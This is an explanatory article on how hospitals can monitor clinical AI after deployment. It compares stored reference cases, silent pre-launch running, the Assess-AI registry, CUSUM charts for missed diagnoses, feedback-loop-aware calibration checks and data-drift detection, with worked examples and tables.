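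Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that these requirements are practical or that they help patients. Current practice falls well short of the requirements. In a review the paper cites, 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges had no human expert check the judge. Developers would also have to keep finding new cases, because a hidden test stops being independent once they use its results to decide what to change next.

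## Can known cases, pooled data and statistical tracking supply the comparison?

When two AI systems disagree, someone still has to find out which is right. A stored case with an established diagnosis avoids that step, because a hospital can run the case through the system and immediately check its answer against that diagnosis.

Clinical laboratories have long checked themselves this way. In proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment, an outside organisation sends identical samples to many laboratories. Each laboratory analyses them as if they came from patients, and the organiser compares the results with a reference value or with those of the other laboratories. A laboratory can learn that its sodium readings have always been 3% too high, even if nothing there has changed. Britain's PERFORMS scheme tests breast-screening readers in a similar way. They judge sets of difficult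 mammograms with established diagnoses and see how they compare with their colleagues.

In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) treat independent testing at several sites as the nearest equivalent for a machine-learning system, but caution that a set of labelled cases is not a certified reference material. Chemists can trace a laboratory's reference value through a documented chain of calibrations, whereas the label on a scan may be only the agreed opinion of several experts.

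### The same cases after every update

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that makers of AI for reading mammograms update their software regularly. Li and Plebani want a model reassessed whenever its developer retrains it or changes its alert threshold, or when a hospital changes how data reach it.

Reusing the same cases makes this reassessment more sensitive. Suppose a hospital keeps 200 mammograms with proven cancers, of which the old version finds 180 and the new one 170. If each version had read a different set of 200, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. When both read the same images, the hospital can focus on the cases where they differ. If the new version misses 12 cancers that the old one found, and finds 2 that the old one missed, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The hospital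 can also examine the 12 images to see what they have in common.

A fixed set of known cases goes out of date because hospitals change their equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit didn't measure the effect on AI, but it warns that developers probably trained their systems on older images than hospitals now produce.

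The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a site where the AI flagged almost half of all examinations, three times as many as before, after a routine upgrade to the mammography machine's software. Staff fixed the problem by setting a new threshold for the upgraded software. A stored test set would not have revealed this fault, because neither the AI nor the stored images had changed, so the hospital needed test cases from the upgraded machine.

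Even mammography devices in use at the same time can need different AI settings. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one AI program on images from three devices. Giving each device its own threshold for flagging mammograms reduced the number flagged by nearly a third.

Test cases can also leak into a system's training. Suppose a developer has trained a system on 100 of the hospital's 200 cancers, and the system now recognises all of those but only 80 of the others. It will score 90%, although it would find only 80% of cancers in new patients. Li and Plebani also describe subtler leaks, such as when a developer calculates the settings for preparing the data before removing the test cases, so that those cases influence the settings. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping its cases private and replacing some of them each year.

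No set of known cases can represent every future patient. If a rare type makes up 2% of cancers, a set of 200 cancers will contain about four. A set built from adults cannot show how well a system works in children, and the Royal College cites research that could not establish, for 41% of radiology AI devices, whether they were suitable for children.

### Running the system silently before launch

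Silent running tests a system on the hospital's current patients and equipment while physicians work without its output. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports a five-week silent run of 12 models at Stanford Health Care. Whenever a clinician ordered certain blood tests, the models predicted whether each result would be abnormal. The researchers had already tested the models on records from 2015 to 2021.

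All 12 models did worse on live patients. The probability that a model ranked an abnormal result above a normal one fell by one to eight percentage points, about five on average. It fell from 79% to 71% for sodium, but only from 80% to 79% for calcium. Random variation could explain some of the smaller drops, but not the overall pattern.

Corbin and colleagues suggest several causes. Patients or practice may have changed since 2021. Some information in the research database may not have been available when the live model needed it, and the researchers may have matched some items imperfectly between the two databases. The models did better when more of their inputs were available. The researchers recommend using the silent results, not the earlier ones, to decide whether to launch a model. Computing for the trial cost less than $300, although a hospital would also need staff to connect and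 maintain the system.

This evaluation had an unusually good reference standard because the laboratory analysed every sample, whatever the model predicted. After launch, physicians would stop ordering some of the tests that could show whether the predictions were right, because the models are meant to discourage tests with predictable results.

Silent running can also reveal practical faults. CHARTwatch, the Toronto system that warns of deterioration on medical wards, ran silently from November 2019. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that during this period the hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the team had to rescale the results before the model could use them. The team also found unreliable database connections and removed the medication records and nursing notes that depended on them, with no loss of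 performance.

The team had chosen an alert threshold at which they expected 40% of patients with alerts to deteriorate. In the silent period 31% did, and after launch 27% did. The silent-period figure is a better measure of the model, because staff who respond to an alert can prevent a deterioration or bring forward a transfer that counts as a deterioration.

A system that does well on old cases still needs testing on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 examinations from five NHS services, with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting care, and found that the new data differed enough to require a different threshold.

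Follow-up is still needed to find errors that the physicians and the AI share. The Royal College suggests comparing silent AI results with radiologists' reports and having an expert settle disagreements. This shows what the AI would have added, but not what both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### What a registry can compare

A registry can pool results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, runs one called Assess-AI. It covers 12 uses, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks (American College of Radiology, 2026). Christoph Wald, the College's vice chair, says in Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that AI doesn't necessarily work in a practice as it did in testing before sale.

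For each scan, hospitals send the registry the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics and technical information such as scanner type. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* describe how a language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a brain bleed. The registry calculates how often this answer agrees with the AI's result. The College calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred it from the report and no radiologist labelled the scan for the registry.

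Each hospital can compare its agreement rate with the national rate and with those of similar hospitals. If agreement falls, staff can look up the affected scans. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a scanner upgrade lowers agreement at one site. The College's descriptions of the registry contain no results on how well any product performs.

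Agreement between radiologists and the AI is a poor measure of the AI's accuracy when radiologists differ in how much they defer to it. Suppose the same system misses 10 of 100 brain bleeds at each of two hospitals. Radiologists at the first hospital find 8 of the 10, while those at the second find 2. The first hospital therefore records 8 disagreements over these patients and the second records 2, so the system seems more accurate at the second hospital even though it missed the same number of bleeds at both.

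The language model can also misread reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine language-model agents read the reports of 29,766 head CT scans to assess a triage tool for brain bleeds. The best performers scored 0.78 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If misreadings are equally common at every hospital, a registry can still compare hospitals, but its rates will be wrong.

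The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common the condition is among the patients. If a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about two-thirds of its warnings are correct where 10% of patients have a bleed, but only about a quarter are correct where 2% do. Coombs and colleagues recommend checking how common the condition is locally before blaming the product.

The choice of comparison also limits what a registry can reveal. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) shows a hospital's agreement rate beside the national rate for the same use and the same algorithm. This chart can show a hospital that a product works unusually badly there. It will look normal if the product misses the same kind of bleed at every hospital, or if a rival product is much better. The College could investigate both problems with its pooled data, but it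 would need a trustworthy diagnosis for at least a sample of the scans.

### A running score for missed diagnoses

Pooling also makes it practical to track missed diagnoses as they are discovered. A common tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect when a process goes wrong. The chart updates a score after each patient rather than after a fixed number of patients.

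Suppose a hospital group accepts a miss rate of 10% and wants an alarm if the rate rises to 20%. The score starts at zero and counts only patients who turn out to have the disease. A miss is twice as likely at the alarming rate as at the acceptable one, and a detection is slightly less likely. The changes in the score are the natural logarithms of these ratios:

change after a miss = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) ≈ +0.69

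change after a detection = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) ≈ −0.12

The score never falls below zero. Without this rule, 100 detections in a row would take it to −12, and a system that then failed completely could miss 21 patients before the score reached 3. Here is one possible run, with the alarm limit set at 3:

| Patients with the disease, in order | Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed | +0.69 | 0.69 |
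| 3 detected | −0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 missed | +1.38 | 1.71 |
| 2 detected | −0.24 | 1.47 |
| 1 missed | +0.69 | 2.16 |
| 1 detected | −0.12 | 2.04 |
| 2 missed | +1.38 | 3.42, alarm |

The hospital has to choose the limit. A lower limit gives earlier warning but more false alarms. The next table shows the average number of patients with the disease the chart needs before it raises an alarm.

| Alarm limit | If the miss rate is still 10% (a false alarm) | If the miss rate is 20% |
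|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 180 patients | About 32 patients |
| 3 | About 630 patients | About 53 patients |
| 4 | About 1,700 patients | About 73 patients |

Raising the limit from 2 to 4 makes false alarms about nine times rarer but only slightly more than doubles the average delay. With a limit of 3, a family doctor who sees ten such patients a year would wait about five years for a true alarm. A hospital group with 500 a year would wait five to six weeks and get a false alarm about every 15 months.

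Detecting an error confined to one kind of patient requires a separate chart for those patients. If the group divided its 500 patients into ten equal categories, a doubled miss rate in one category would take about a year to trigger an alarm.

These delays begin only when the hospital learns each patient's true diagnosis, which can take years for a missed cancer. The chart also relies on complete follow-up, because it would seldom raise an alarm if half the misses were never discovered.

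### Tracking predictions that change treatment

A simple chart of outcomes can mislead when treatment prevents the events a system predicts. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng and colleagues examine a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Physicians who see a high predicted risk can arrange a follow-up appointment within five days, which may prevent the return.

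The researchers compare three standards that a hospital could monitor:

1. On average, the model's high-risk and low-risk predictions should each be right at least a set share of the time.
2. The same should hold within each group of patients that the hospital has named in advance, such as an age group.
3. The predicted risk should not be more extreme than the true risk for any kind of patient. For example, a model that predicts 90% for patients with a true risk of 70% is overconfident.

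They also compare data collected when physicians decide freely who gets a follow-up appointment with data collected when the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities. This random assignment differs from a holdout set because it randomises the treatment, not access to the score.

For the first two standards, the researchers correct for treatment by weighting patients. If 20 of 100 similar patients had no follow-up appointment, each of those 20 counts five times when the hospital estimates what would have happened to all 100 without one. The correction is impossible if every such patient got an appointment, which becomes more likely as physicians follow the model more closely. If physicians choose the treatment freely, the hospital must also have recorded everything that influenced both their choice and the patient's risk. The third standard requires no weights, but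 it requires the same complete records if physicians choose the treatment.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 500 patients, in which the true risk rose by 10 or 20 percentage points for some or all patients. They set each chart to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A simple chart that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when risk rose for all patients, partly because successful treatment had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in other situations.

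Among the charts that allowed for treatment, those for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because randomisation left fewer of them. It made little difference to the charts for overconfidence.

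A hospital could therefore monitor some treatment-changing predictions without randomising anybody. However, an alarm would be harder to interpret, because a model that was slightly overconfident for a small group from the start could also trigger it. The simulations also assumed that the hospital had recorded everything relevant, which is rarely true in practice.

Kopanitsa's 2026 results also support this. On average, the four systems' calibration worsened sooner than their ranking, but Kopanitsa didn't correct for treatment.

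### Watching for drift without outcomes

Hospitals can look for problems before patient outcomes are known by checking whether the data have changed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested this on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They used a statistical test to check whether its predictions for two sets of patients had the same distribution. This check didn't require data on which patients had died.

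It detected differences between types of hospital, and between patients who came from nursing homes and those who did not. It also detected changes in how often physicians at one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for blood clots. The model did worse for several groups of patients after these changes. For people with respiratory disease, its ranking measure fell by 0.12.

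The test found no shift when two hospitals adopted the more sensitive troponin test, the same kind of change that had forced the CHARTwatch team to rescale its data. These findings are compatible because a detector that examines predictions won't detect a new laboratory method if the predictions stay much the same. How much they change depends on how heavily the model relies on that laboratory test result.

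The choice of period can affect whether a shift is detected. When the researchers compared the whole Covid-19 pandemic period with earlier years, they found no shift. With a moving window of 14 days, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues also used detected shifts to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that during the pandemic this raised the ranking measure by 0.44 over a model left unchanged. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. The measure can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing.

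The data can change without diagnoses getting worse. If a hospital opens a ward for older people, the average age of its patients will rise, but the system may diagnose each of them just as accurately. In Kopanitsa's study, changes in patient demographics had almost no association with calibration. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that ran a daily test with a 1% threshold would get an alarm on three or four days a year even if nothing had changed.

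Stable data do not mean that diagnoses are good. If a new drug halves the risk of a complication, patients may look the same as before, but the system's predictions will be twice as high as they should be. A system that has always missed one kind of tumour will also produce stable results.

Even a large fall in sensitivity may barely alter the number of warnings. The invented screening programme flags 135 of every 1,000 people, 95 of them false alarms. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the programme would still flag 115. Chance alone typically moves a monthly count of this size by about 11 in either direction, so the hospital could easily overlook the fall in its first month.

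*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) therefore treats such signals as a way to decide what to investigate. It proposes comparing a system's inputs and outputs with those at launch, having reviewers examine uncertain cases first, and checking whether the AI or the data supply caused an alarm.

### Which method finds which failure

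| Method | A sudden fault | A constant error from the start | Stalled improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Yes, if the AI software changed and staff rerun the cases | Yes, for the kinds of case in the set | Yes, if a better system reads the same cases |
| Silent running before launch | Only a fault that appears before launch | Yes, with follow-up of cleared patients | Yes, if a better system runs beside it |
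| Registry of agreement with reports | Yes, if agreement changes | Mostly errors peculiar to one hospital | Only if it compares different products against reliable diagnoses |
| Control chart of misses | Yes, once enough outcomes arrive | Yes, if the acceptable rate comes from outside | No |
| Checks on inputs and outputs | Often, before outcomes arrive | No | No |

A hospital's own past is a useful comparison for detecting a sudden fault. Checks on inputs and outputs can give the first warning, and a control chart can confirm the harm. The hospital needs an outside standard to detect a constant error. If a system has missed 20% of cases since its first day and the hospital sets the chart's acceptable rate from the first year of use, a 20% miss rate will look normal on the chart. The hospital could instead take the acceptable rate from a trial, or from a silent run with thorough follow-up.

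Only results from a better method can reveal stalled improvement, and stored cases are the cheapest source of such results. Each year a hospital could add recent scans from its current machines to its stored cases, including a random sample from patients the system had cleared, and establish the diagnoses by biopsy or follow-up. It could then invite several developers to test their systems on the scans without releasing the answers. If the hospital's own system found 160 of 200 cancers and a rival found 180 with no more false alarms, the hospital would know, without having changed any patient's care to find out, that it could do better.
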